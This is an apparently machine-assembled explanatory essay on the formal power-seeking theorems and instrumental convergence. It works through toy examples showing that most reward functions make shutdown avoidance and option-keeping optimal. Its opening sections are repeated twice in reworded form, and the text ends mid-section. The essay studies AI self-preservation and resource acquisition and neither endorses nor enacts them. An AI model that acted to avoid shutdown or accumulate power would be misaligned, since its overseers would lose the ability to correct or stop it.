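# Why formal power-seeking results concern how a system chooses, not what it knows

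## What are the power-seeking theorems, and what is a decision procedure?

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results showing that, under stated conditions, most objectives a decision-maker could have favour actions that keep its future options open, such as staying switched on rather than shutting down. People who worry that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might take control away from humans often cite these results. A capable enough machine could prove the theorems itself, which raises the question of whether being able to prove that seeking power is usually optimal makes a system inclined to seek it.

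There is a good case for answering no. It depends on what exactly the theorems assume, and on what "knowing about power-seeking" means.

### The idea before the mathematics

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. It also has a reason to acquire energy and matter, since more of them would help it play. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the lecture, calls such motives "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) allows exceptions for "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off.

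Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The thesis is that certain means raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, protecting one's final goals from alteration, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that the word "power" is not prominent in either author, but that many if not all of the proposed means fit under that heading.

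Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims at the word "therefore". The first, which he calls Goal Realization, is that certain things would help agents with many different goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that many agents would pursue those things. You can accept the first and still want an argument for the second.

Bostrom's informal thesis depends partly on what an agent understands. He expects his way of predicting behaviour to work better on more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to "recognize the true instrumental reasons" for acting. But understanding is not enough, because those reasons exist only for an agent that already has a suitable final goal. Bostrom holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. He notes that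 David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire would support his thesis, but that his thesis does not depend on it.

Nobody had given "a wide range of goals" a precise meaning. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) did so by counting variants of an objective in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (usually cited in its 2021 version). They showed that in environments with certain symmetries, at least as many variants of any objective make it optimal to keep options open as make it optimal to give them up. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the requirement that the agent choose optimally and got the same kind of majority for any way of choosing that one can redirect by rearranging its input.

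### A robot in a hall

A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. A robot in a hall can press its own off switch or walk into a corridor. From the corridor, it can go to a kitchen or a garden. Once it is off, in the kitchen, or in the garden, it stays that way permanently.

Each situation the robot can be in is a *state*, and this robot has five: hall, corridor, kitchen, garden and off. Each move it can make in a state is an *action*. The states, the actions and the rule that determines what follows each action make up most of a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

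A *policy* assigns an action to every state. The robot has four policies, because it has two actions in the hall, two in the corridor, and no real choice anywhere else. To rank them we need a *reward function*, which gives each state a number. Suppose the reward per step is 10 for off, 5 for the kitchen, and 0 for the garden, hall and corridor. We also need a *discount rate* γ, between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so later rewards count less. An *optimal policy* earns the largest discounted total.

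If the robot presses the switch, it collects a reward of 10 at every step from the first onwards, for a total of 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10γ/(1 − γ). The kitchen takes one step longer to reach and gives half the reward per step, for a total of 5γ²/(1 − γ). Switching off gives the larger total at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, so a robot with this reward function should switch itself off.

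If we swap two of the numbers, off is worth 5 and the kitchen 10. A rearrangement like this, which keeps the same values but changes which states receive them, is a *permutation* of the reward function. Switching off now earns 5γ/(1 − γ) and going to the kitchen earns 10γ²/(1 − γ), so going to the kitchen is better whenever γ is above one half. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 81 for the kitchen and 45 for switching off. At γ = 0.4, they are about 2.7 for the kitchen and 3.3 for switching off, so the robot presses the switch.

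There are six ways to distribute 10, 5 and 0 among off, kitchen and garden while the hall and corridor stay at 0. When γ is above one half, switching off is optimal only in the two that assign 10 to off. In the other four, the robot goes down the corridor, which is the sense in which "most" objectives favour keeping options open. When γ is below one half, switching off is optimal in four of the six. Counts like these depend on conditions, which deserve as much attention as the conclusion.

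### What counts as a decision procedure

Choosing optimally is only one way to get from an objective to an outcome. Turner and Tadepalli describe this step much more generally, as a function p(X | θ) that takes a set of outcomes X and a parameter setting θ and returns the probability that the system brings about one of the outcomes in X. The parameter is whatever directs the choice, often a reward function or a utility function, the latter of which scores final outcomes directly.

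A decision procedure is any function that takes a parameter setting θ and returns the probability of each outcome. For an optimal robot in the hall, θ is the list of rewards. If the rewards are 10 for the off state, 5 for the kitchen and 0 for the garden, the procedure assigns probability 1 to the off state and 0 to the other two end states.

The definition includes some odd procedures. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate it with a simplified Pac-Man, in which the player either dies at once to a ghost or survives to reach a cherry or an apple. One procedure picks the outcome with the highest utility. Another picks among the three at random and ignores its parameter. A third has no utilities; it takes a whole number from 1 to 6, goes to the ghost if the number is 1, and avoids the ghost otherwise. The last, which they call stubborn, goes to the ghost whatever the input. All four are decision procedures,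 but their theorem doesn't cover the stubborn one, because no change of input turns it away from the ghost.

The definition doesn't depend on what happens between input and output. For example, three robots in the hall could choose their routes in different ways. The first works out the discounted sums before it moves. The second has walked these routes so often that it turns the right way by habit. The third follows a printed card that lists which way to go for every possible set of rewards. If the three behave alike for every setting of θ, they have the same decision procedure, and the theorem has the same implications for all of them, even though nobody would say the card understands that open options are useful.

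A decision procedure also doesn't have to belong to an agent. Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to the process of training a system to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The training process takes θ as input and produces a trained policy, and the outcomes are the courses of play that result from this policy. One can redirect the training process, and the policy it produces may or may not seek power. They also caution that a trained system may not be pursuing the reward function that its designers used in training.

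Tarsney objects that the existing results make fairly specific assumptions, namely that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, or was trained to, and that it faces a particular kind of decision problem. That is a fair description of the 2021 theorem, but it fits the 2022 result less well, because the 2022 result also covers procedures that don't maximise anything, such as one that consults a number from 1 to 6.

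Omohundro also said that he did not care whether an intelligent system consisted of "neural nets, production systems, theorem provers" or something else, since all of them face the same pressures. He had just defined such a system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, so he was not claiming that all theorem-proving software has drives. A robot that uses a theorem prover to plan its moves meets that definition. It is much less obvious that a prover does if it only takes a mathematical statement and returns a proof.

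### Three things that "knowing" can mean

Saying that a system "knows about power-seeking" can mean at least three different things, and in people each often occurs without the others.

Knowledge can mean *propositional knowledge*, which is knowing that something is true, such as that a theorem holds. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands why a chess robot should protect itself, and explains it to his friends. The boy has grasped the informal core of the theorems. Presumably he could not build a machine that resists shutdown, and the explanation gives him no reason to want one.

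Knowledge can also mean *know-how*, the ability to bring an outcome about. For example, a locksmith might be able to open every door in town without ever having heard of instrumental convergence or wanting to enter anyone else's house.

Or it can mean a *disposition*, which is what someone would choose if given the opportunity. A toddler who grabs every toy within reach has a disposition to acquire resources, even though he doesn't understand why toys are useful and can't stop his older sister from taking them back.

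A disposition in this sense depends only on what someone does in a given situation, whether or not they feel an urge to do it. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for this reason. He observed that nobody would say people have a drive to file their tax returns, although filing is a sensible means to many ends and typical adults do it.

Turner and colleagues base their measure of power on what philosophers call the dispositional view, which defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Despite the name, power in this sense is much closer to know-how than to disposition, so the locksmith has plenty of it without any inclination to use it.

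People who have thought hard about the subject can also know that a resource is useful without being disposed to seize it. Thorstad has no doubt that money would help him achieve many of his goals. He writes that this doesn't mean he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. I think the example is right, but it proves less than it may seem to.

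## What are the power-seeking theorems, and what is a decision procedure?

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results showing that, under stated conditions, most of the objectives one could give a decision-maker favour actions that keep its later options open, such as staying switched on rather than shutting down. People who worry that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might take control away from humans often cite these results. But a capable enough machine could prove the theorems itself. Does being able to prove that seeking power is usually optimal incline a system to seek power?

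There is a good case for answering no. It depends on what exactly the theorems assume, and on what "knowing about power-seeking" means.

### The idea before the mathematics

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. It also has a reason to acquire energy and matter, since more of them would help it play. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the lecture, calls these drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) mentions "perverse" goals to which the argument doesn't apply, such as the goal of turning oneself off.

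Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom's thesis is that certain means raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The means he lists are self-preservation, protecting one's final goals from alteration, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that neither author uses the word "power" prominently, but adds that many if not all of the proposed means fit under that heading.

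In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) splits Bostrom's thesis at the word "therefore" into two claims. The first, which he calls Goal Realization, is that certain things would help agents with many different goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that many agents would go after those things. One can accept the first claim and still want an argument for the second.

Bostrom's informal argument depends partly on what an agent understands. He expects his way of predicting behaviour to work better on more intelligent agents because they are more likely to "recognize the true instrumental reasons" for acting. But understanding is not enough, because those reasons exist only for an agent that already has a suitable final goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He notes that David Hume's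 view of motivation, on which beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, would support this thesis, but that the thesis could survive if Hume were wrong.

Neither author gave "a wide range of goals" a precise meaning. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019, usually cited in its 2021 version) does so by counting variants of an objective. It shows that in environments with certain symmetries, at least as many variants of any objective make it optimal to keep options open as to give them up. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent choose optimally. It shows the same kind of majority for any way of choosing that one can redirect towards the larger set of options by rearranging its input.

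### A robot in a hall

A small example introduces most of the terms. A robot in a hall can either press its own off switch or walk into a corridor. From the corridor, it can go on to a kitchen or a garden. Once it is off, in the kitchen or in the garden, it stays that way permanently.

The robot can be in five situations, called *states*: hall, corridor, kitchen, garden and off. Each move it can make in a state is an *action*. The states, the actions and the rule that determines what follows each action make up most of a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

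A *policy* assigns an action to every state. The robot has four policies, because it has two actions in the hall, two in the corridor, and no real choice anywhere else. Ranking them requires a *reward function*, which gives each state a number, and a *discount rate* γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. Suppose the reward per step is 10 for off, 5 for the kitchen, and 0 for the garden, hall and corridor. An *optimal policy* earns the largest discounted total.

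If the robot presses the switch, it collects a reward of 10 at every step from the first onwards, for a total of 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10γ/(1 − γ). The kitchen takes one step longer to reach and gives half the reward per step, so that route earns 5γ²/(1 − γ). Switching off earns more at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, so a robot with this reward function should switch itself off, and this is not paradoxical.

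Swapping two of the numbers makes off worth 5 and the kitchen 10. This is a *permutation* of the reward function, which keeps the same values but changes which states receive them. Switching off now earns 5γ/(1 − γ) and going to the kitchen earns 10γ²/(1 − γ), so going to the kitchen earns more whenever γ is above one half. At γ = 0.9 the totals are 81 for the kitchen and 45 for the switch. At γ = 0.4 they are about 2.7 and 3.3, so the impatient robot presses the switch.

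There are six ways to distribute 10, 5 and 0 among off, kitchen and garden while the hall and corridor stay at 0. When γ is above one half, switching off is optimal only in the two cases that put the 10 on off. The other four make going down the corridor optimal, which is the sense in which "most" objectives favour keeping options open. When γ is below one half, switching off is optimal in four of the six cases, so counts like these depend on conditions such as the value of γ.

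### What counts as a decision procedure

Choosing optimally is only one way to get from an objective to an outcome. Turner and Tadepalli use a much more general function, p(X | θ), which gives the probability that a system with parameter setting θ brings about one of the outcomes in the set X. The parameter is whatever directs the choice, often a reward function or a utility function that scores final outcomes directly.

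A decision procedure is any function that takes a parameter setting θ and returns the probability of each outcome. For an optimal robot in the hall, θ is the list of rewards. If the rewards are 10 for the off state, 5 for the kitchen and 0 for the garden, the procedure assigns probability 1 to the off state and 0 to the other two end states.

The definition of a decision procedure includes some odd cases. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate it with a simplified Pac-Man, in which the player either dies at once to a ghost or survives to reach a cherry or an apple. One procedure picks the outcome with the highest utility. Another ignores its parameter and picks among the three outcomes at random. A third has no utilities; it takes a whole number from 1 to 6, goes to the ghost if the number is 1, and avoids the ghost otherwise. The last, which they call stubborn, goes to the ghost whatever the input.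 Their theorem covers all of these except the stubborn procedure, because no input makes it avoid the ghost.

The definition depends only on inputs and outputs. Suppose there are three robots in the hall. The first works out the discounted sums before it moves. The second has walked these routes so often that it turns the right way by habit. The third carries a printed card that lists which way to go for every possible set of rewards. If all three behave alike for every setting of θ, they have the same decision procedure, and whatever the theorem implies about one it implies about the others, even though nobody would say the card understands that open options are useful.

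A decision procedure doesn't have to belong to an agent. Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to the whole process of training a system to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The training process takes θ as input and produces a trained policy, and the outcomes are the courses of play that result from this policy. One can redirect the training process, and the policy it produces may or may not seek power. Turner and Tadepalli also caution that a trained system does not necessarily pursue the reward function its designers used in training.

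Tarsney complains that the existing results make fairly specific assumptions: that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, or that someone trained it to, and that it faces a particular kind of decision problem. That is an accurate description of the 2021 theorem, but it fits the 2022 result less well, which also covers procedures that don't maximise anything, such as one that uses a number from 1 to 6.

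Omohundro likewise told his audience that he did not care whether a system consisted of "neural nets, production systems, theorem provers" or something else, since all of them face the same pressures. He was talking about intelligent systems, which he had just defined as systems that take the actions most likely to accomplish their goals. A robot that uses a theorem prover to plan its moves meets that definition. It is much less obvious that a prover does if it only takes a mathematical statement and returns a proof.

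### What "knowing about power-seeking" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different things, and people show all the time that each can occur without the others.

Knowledge can mean *propositional knowledge*, which is knowing that something is true, such as that a theorem holds. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands why a chess robot should protect itself, and explains it to his friends. The boy has grasped the informal core of the theorems. Presumably he could not build a machine that resists shutdown, and the explanation gives him no reason to want one.

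Knowledge can also mean *know-how*, the ability to bring about an outcome. For example, a locksmith may be able to open every door in town, but she has never heard of instrumental convergence and doesn't want to enter anyone else's house.

Or it can mean a *disposition*, which is what someone would choose if given the opportunity. A toddler who grabs every toy within reach has a disposition to acquire resources, even though he has no theory of why toys are useful and can't stop his older sister from taking them back.

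A disposition in this sense is a matter of what someone does in a given situation, and it need not feel like an urge. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for this reason. He observed that nobody would normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although filing may well be a sensible means to many of their ends.

Turner and colleagues base their measure of power on what philosophers call the dispositional view, which defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The name is misleading, because power in this sense is much closer to know-how than to disposition. The locksmith, for example, has plenty of this power without being inclined to use it.

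People, too, can know that a means is useful without being disposed to use it. Thorstad has no doubt that money would help him achieve many of his goals. He writes that it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The example doesn't show that such knowledge has no effect on behavior. Someone who cared only about money would act differently after learning that the vault was open.

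The formal model represents both know-how and disposition. Know-how determines which outcomes the system can choose among, so a robot that can't open the corridor door has only the switch left. A disposition is what the decision procedure returns. Propositional knowledge has no symbol of its own, and the sums for the robot in the hall are the same whether or not it knows of any power-seeking theorem.

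This suggests that the theorems have no premise about what a system knows, and that a system can therefore prove them without acting as they describe. Readers can check the first claim in the definitions. The second is an inference and needs more care, because the lack of a premise about knowledge shows only that these theorems don't link knowing to choosing, and something else might link them. Searching for a proof involves a series of choices, and Turner and colleagues recall Marvin Minsky's worry that an agent set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, might turn the planet into computing resources. Language models raise a different difficulty, because the texts they learn from, including texts about power-seeking machines, help shape what they do.

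## How does power-seeking follow from optimal choice across many reward functions?

Turner and colleagues illustrate their 2021 theorems with an eight-state environment, slightly bigger than the robot's hall. From the start state, an agent can shut down, which puts it in the state *off* permanently, or it can enter a room on the left or one on the right. It can't leave either room once inside.

The left room has an entrance, L0, and two states beyond it, L1 and L2. The right room has matching states R0, R1 and R2. From an entrance the agent moves to either of the two states beyond it, and after that it can go back and forth between them. The rooms differ only in where the agent can stay put. It can stay in L1, R1 or R2, but from L2 it has to move to L1 at the next step.

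So the right room offers everything the left room does, plus the chance to stay in R2. To turn this into a result about most reward functions, we need to describe what the agent can do without mentioning rewards.

### Visit distributions

A *state visit distribution* lists how often a policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less. The entry for a state x is

f(x) = Σ γ^t × (probability that the agent is in x at time t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

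For example, an agent that goes left and settles in L1 makes 1 visit to the start state, γ visits to L0 and γ² + γ³ + … = γ²/(1 − γ) visits to L1. Those entries are 1, ½ and ½ when γ = ½. The entries add up to 1/(1 − γ) for every policy.

The value of a policy is the sum of f(x) × R(x) over all states x, where R(x) is the reward in x. The environment determines which lists f are available, and the reward function determines the value of each.

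The start state has eleven visit distributions: one for shutting down, four for going left and six for going right. Several can never be the single best choice. For instance, alternating between R1 and R2 never beats staying in whichever of the two has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such visit distributions *dominated* and show that ignoring them doesn't change the best value. The five that remain are shutting down, settling in L1, alternating between L2 and L1 starting with L2, settling in R1, and settling in R2.

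### Optimality probability and POWER

Suppose we don't know the agent's reward function but have a probability distribution D over the possibilities. The *optimality probability* of an action a in state s is the probability that a reward function drawn from D has at least one optimal policy that takes a in s. If two actions tie for best, both count as optimal.

Suppose D draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and let γ approach 1, so that only the average reward per step matters. Shutting down then earns the reward of off. Going right earns the larger of the rewards in R1 and R2. Going left earns the larger of L1's reward and the average of the L1 and L2 rewards. Integrating gives an optimality probability of about 0.24 for shutting down, 0.29 for going left and 0.47 for going right.

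POWER measures states instead of actions. Turner and colleagues start from the best value the agent can get from a state, averaged over reward functions. That average has two defects. It includes the reward of the state the agent is already in, which the agent can't change, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Subtracting the present reward and rescaling fixes both:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

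Here V\*(s, γ) is the value of an optimal policy starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from D.

An agent in off collects R(off) forever, so V\* is R(off)/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(off) leaves γ/(1 − γ) × R(off), and multiplying by the scaling factor gives R(off). With uniform rewards, R(off) averages ½, so the POWER of off is ½.

An agent in R1 can spend every later step in R1 or every later step in R2. The same cancellation leaves the larger of the two rewards. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so the POWER of R1 is 2/3 at every discount rate.

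From L1, the agent stays if R(L1) is at least as large as R(L2), and the expression equals R(L1). If R(L2) is larger, the agent alternates between the two, and the expression equals (R(L2) + γR(L1))/(1 + γ). Both cases can be written as (max(R(L1), R(L2)) + γR(L1))/(1 + γ), which has an average of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). At γ = ½ this is about 0.61, between the averages for off (½) and R1 (2/3). As γ approaches 0, the average rises to 2/3, because only the next step counts and the agent has two choices for that step from L1, as from R1. As γ approaches 1, the average falls to about 0.58, because the agent can be in L2 only every other step.

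The entrances L0 and R0 have the same POWER as L1 and R1 because they offer the same choices from the next step on. Going right therefore leads to more POWER than going left, and going left leads to more than shutting down. Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER.

Two proven bounds also give a sense of POWER's scale. POWER can't exceed the average of the highest reward anywhere in the environment, which is 8/9 for eight rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. And if the agent can step from one state to another and back again, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. This difference is small for a patient agent, whose γ is close to 1, so large changes in its POWER come from moves it can't quickly undo.

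An earlier measure in this area is information-theoretic empowerment. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach in n steps. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which empowerment keeps alternating between odd and even n, so it does not converge as n grows. They preferred a measure based on value partly for that reason.

### What "most" means

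All these numbers depend on D. If we were certain that the reward is 1 in off and 0 everywhere else, off would have a POWER of 1, R1 would have a POWER of 0, and shutting down would be the only optimal action. A general result has to hold whichever reward functions we start with.

Turner and colleagues group all the permutations of a reward function together and call the group its *orbit*. For the robot in the hall, the earlier count of six kept the hall and the corridor at 0. The full orbit has 20 members because it also includes the cases where the hall or the corridor gets the 10 or the 5. At γ = 0.9, the corridor is the better choice in 14 of them and the switch in 6. At γ = 0.4, the corridor still leads, by 13 to 7.

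A comparison holds for *most* reward functions, in the paper's sense, if in every orbit it holds strictly for at least as many members as the reverse comparison does. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which ties abstain. This sense of "most" is weak because an even split is enough, but demanding because the condition must hold in every orbit. The definition also applies to distributions over reward functions, whose orbits are formed by the same kind of rearrangement. Since a distribution can put all its weight on one reward function, the results cover the case where we know exactly what the agent is optimising.

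### The swap

One permutation swaps L0 with R0, L1 with R1 and L2 with R2, and leaves the start state and off unchanged. It turns each of the four visit distributions that go left into one of the six that go right. For example, settling in L1 becomes settling in R1, and alternating between L2 and L1 becomes alternating between R2 and R1.

One set of visit distributions *contains a copy of* a second set if swapping some pairs of states turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. The right-hand set contains a copy of the left-hand set, but not the other way around, because the swap would have to turn settling in R2 into settling in L2, where the agent can't stay.

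Consider any reward function R for which going left is optimal and going right isn't. Build its twin R′ by giving each right-hand state the reward of its left-hand partner, and the other way round. Then

best right under R′ ≥ best left under R > best right under R ≥ best left under R′

The first inequality holds because every way of going left has a copy on the right, and the copy earns under R′ what the original earned under R. The middle inequality is the assumption about R. The last inequality holds because every way of going left earns under R′ what its copy on the right earned under R, so it can't earn more than the best way of going right under R. Shutting down is worth the same under both reward functions because the swap doesn't change the reward of the "off" state. So going right is optimal under R′ and going left isn't.

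Each reward function that makes left optimal therefore has a twin that makes right optimal. No two of these functions share a twin, because repeating the swap gives back the original function. So right is optimal for at least as many members of the orbit as left is.

Often, more reward functions favor going right than going left. Suppose the reward is 1 in both L2 and R2 and 0 elsewhere. Going right earns 1 at every step once the agent reaches R2, while going left earns 1 only every other step. The swap leaves this reward function unchanged, so it adds to the count for right without adding a matching function to the count for left.

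Its orbit consists of the 28 ways to place two 1s among eight states. At γ = ½, going right is optimal and going left isn't in 9 of them, going left is optimal and going right isn't in 6, and both are optimal in another 6. Shutting down is the only optimal action in the remaining 7, which are the ones that place a 1 on the off state.

### The result at every discount rate

Proposition 6.9 puts this in general form. Suppose that the visit distributions available after taking action a in state s contain a copy of those available after taking action a′. Turner and colleagues prove two things, each with its own extra condition:

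- If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then for most distributions over bounded reward functions, a leads to at least as much POWER as a′.
- If the agent can get to the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions in s, or an action equivalent to one of them, then for most distributions a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′.

Both parts hold for every discount rate from 0 to 1. At every rate strictly between 0 and 1, the majority is also one-sided if *a* offers an option outside the copy that is uniquely best for some reward function. Settling in R2 is such an option here.

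The condition on reaching the states beyond a and a′ ensures that swapping the rewards doesn't change the value of other actions. If another action also led to R2, the swap would change that action's value and might make it better than both left and right.

Turner and colleagues suggest that the proposition applies to a robot in a room with a vase. If the robot breaks the vase straight away, it permanently loses options, so optimal policies should tend not to do this.

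The proposition doesn't apply to the choice between going left and shutting down, because the set for going left doesn't contain a copy of the set for shutting down. An agent that shuts down is in its permanent state from the first step, while an agent that goes left has to spend that step in L0, and swapping states can't remove the extra step. In his summary of the model, Thorstad correctly says that right beats left for most reward functions, whatever the discount rate, but he wrongly extends the result to left over shutdown.

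The claim about left and shutdown is false. Take a reward function that is 0 in one state and 1 in the other seven. Its orbit has eight members, one for each place to put the 0. If the 0 is on the off state, going left is optimal and shutting down isn't. If it is on L0 or L1, shutting down is optimal and going left isn't. In the other five cases, both are optimal. So shutting down is better than going left in two cases and worse in one, at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

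### How shutdown avoidance follows

Turner and colleagues derive their shutdown result for an agent that maximizes only its long-run average reward per step. The single step through L0 doesn't affect that average because the agent takes infinitely many steps.

Average reward depends on the share of time the agent ends up spending in each state, called a *recurrent state distribution*. The agent can reach six of these from the start state. It can spend all its time in off, L1, R1 or R2, or divide it equally between L1 and L2 or between R1 and R2. A policy is *average-optimal* if it leads to the distribution with the highest average reward.

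Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these patterns, D and D′. It requires that D contain a copy of D′, and that no non-dominated pattern outside the two sets visit a state that a pattern in either set visits. Then, for most distributions over reward functions, ending up in D is at least as likely to be average-optimal as ending up in D′. With average reward, going left is indeed at least as likely to be optimal as shutting down for most distributions, because swapping off with L1 turns "always in off" into "always in L1". In the orbit with a single 0, each option now beats the other once.

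Corollary 6.14 is the case that matters for shutdown. A state is a *1-cycle* if the agent can stay in it forever. If the agent can be sure of reaching at least two 1-cycles, then for any one of them, ending up somewhere else is at least as likely to be average-optimal under most distributions. If there is a third 1-cycle, it is not also true that under most distributions ending up in the chosen one is at least as likely to be average-optimal as ending up elsewhere. The proof swaps the chosen state with another 1-cycle and leaves everything else unchanged. The condition on other patterns holds automatically because D and D′ together include every pattern.

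The corollary concerns where the agent ends up, not which states it passes through on the way. For example, a robot that could idle in the middle of a room has a 1-cycle at that spot. Average-optimal robots tend not to idle there forever, but they may well roll across it. An agent can't leave the off state, however, so it can end up somewhere else only if it never enters off. Average-optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

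The 2021 paper used "tend" to mean at least half of each orbit, and left open whether more symmetries would make the tendency stronger. Turner and Tadepalli later showed that they do, and that in this environment avoiding off is average-optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit. This is because swapping off with each of the three other 1-cycles, L1, R1 and R2, gives three different twins for every reward function that makes off the only best place to be. Such functions therefore make up at most a quarter of each orbit, which fits the 0.24 calculated earlier for uniform rewards. In a game such as Pac-Man, where a living player can reach thousands of other end points, Turner and Tadepalli think that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it average-optimal to die immediately.

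The 2021 paper doesn't extend the shutdown result to agents that discount slightly. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left to future work whether the same holds for optimality probability. They also conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. This conjecture would worry people most, and it is an extrapolation from the theorems.

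### When seeking POWER is a detour

Defining POWER as an average of optimal values does not guarantee that optimal policies will tend to seek it. Turner and colleagues show this with an environment in which an agent can go north or north-east. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ approaching 1, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Yet going north is optimal with probability 1/3, and going north-east with probability 2/3.

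A simple layout gives these numbers. Suppose the agent can stay in the north state or move on to the north-east state, from which it can go to either of two dead ends. An agent that goes north can still end up in any of three places, and the highest of three uniform rewards averages 3/4. An agent that goes north-east has only the two dead ends, and the higher of two uniform rewards averages 2/3.

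Each of the three places has a one-in-three chance of being the best. If the north state is best, the agent should go north and stay. If one of the dead ends is best, the agent can get there by either route, but going north takes one step longer and loses some reward, because the north state gives less reward than that dead end. So going north-east is better in two cases out of three.

Going north is much better than the alternative under some reward functions and only slightly worse under the others. POWER is an average, so the large gains raise it. Optimality probability measures only how often an action is optimal. Turner and colleagues compare POWER to a mean and optimality probability to a median.

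The example also rules out a weaker version of the suspicion, that actions which seek more POWER for most distributions must be optimal for most distributions. Rearranging independent and identically distributed rewards leaves their distribution unchanged, so the orbit of the uniform distribution has only one member, and for that member going north is less likely to be optimal than going north-east. The north-east routes reach their permanent state at the second step and the northern routes reach theirs at the first or third, so neither set contains a copy of the other and Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply.

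### The premises and where the proof uses them

The argument that right beats left needs four premises at different steps: a finite environment that the agent fully observes, a symmetry between its options, an optimal choice, and a count over permutations.

1. The proof lists the visit distributions that each action makes available. For this it needs finitely many states and actions, fixed rules for what follows each action, and policies that choose according to the actual current state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partially observable.
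2. It finds a swap of states that turns every option on one side into an option on the other. This is the symmetry, and it is a fact about the environment. Irregular randomness in what follows an action can destroy it.
3. It puts the best available value in place of the agent's choice. This is the only use of optimality.
4. It pairs each reward function that makes left the winner with its swapped twin. This takes arithmetic alone, since a visit distribution earns under one reward function exactly what its copy earns under the other.
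5. It counts the members of each orbit, with equal weight for each. Designers don't pick reward functions this way, so whether the count predicts behaviour is a separate question.

The third step uses only a small part of the optimality assumption. Adding options to a set must never lower the set's best value, and the agent must follow the best value when the swap moves that value from left to right. A suboptimal agent might still respond to the swap in the same way.

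## Why does the result survive when the agent is no longer optimal?

The pairing argument for optimal agents requires only that the agent's choice change when the rewards change, not that the agent be good at collecting reward. Turner and Tadepalli based their 2022 theorem on this observation, and their simplified Pac-Man game is small enough to check by hand.

### Six ways to value three outcomes

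Suppose Pac-Man's three outcomes, the ghost, the cherry and the apple, have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders, and in each one a maximiser chooses the outcome with utility 10.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | The maximiser reaches | How to get this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | starting point |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | swap ghost and cherry in row 1 |
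| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | swap ghost and apple in row 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | second starting point |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | swap ghost and cherry in row 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | swap ghost and apple in row 4 |

The maximiser dies under two of the six preference orderings and survives under four. Each ordering in which it dies corresponds to two in which it survives, and those four are all different, so survival is twice as common as death.

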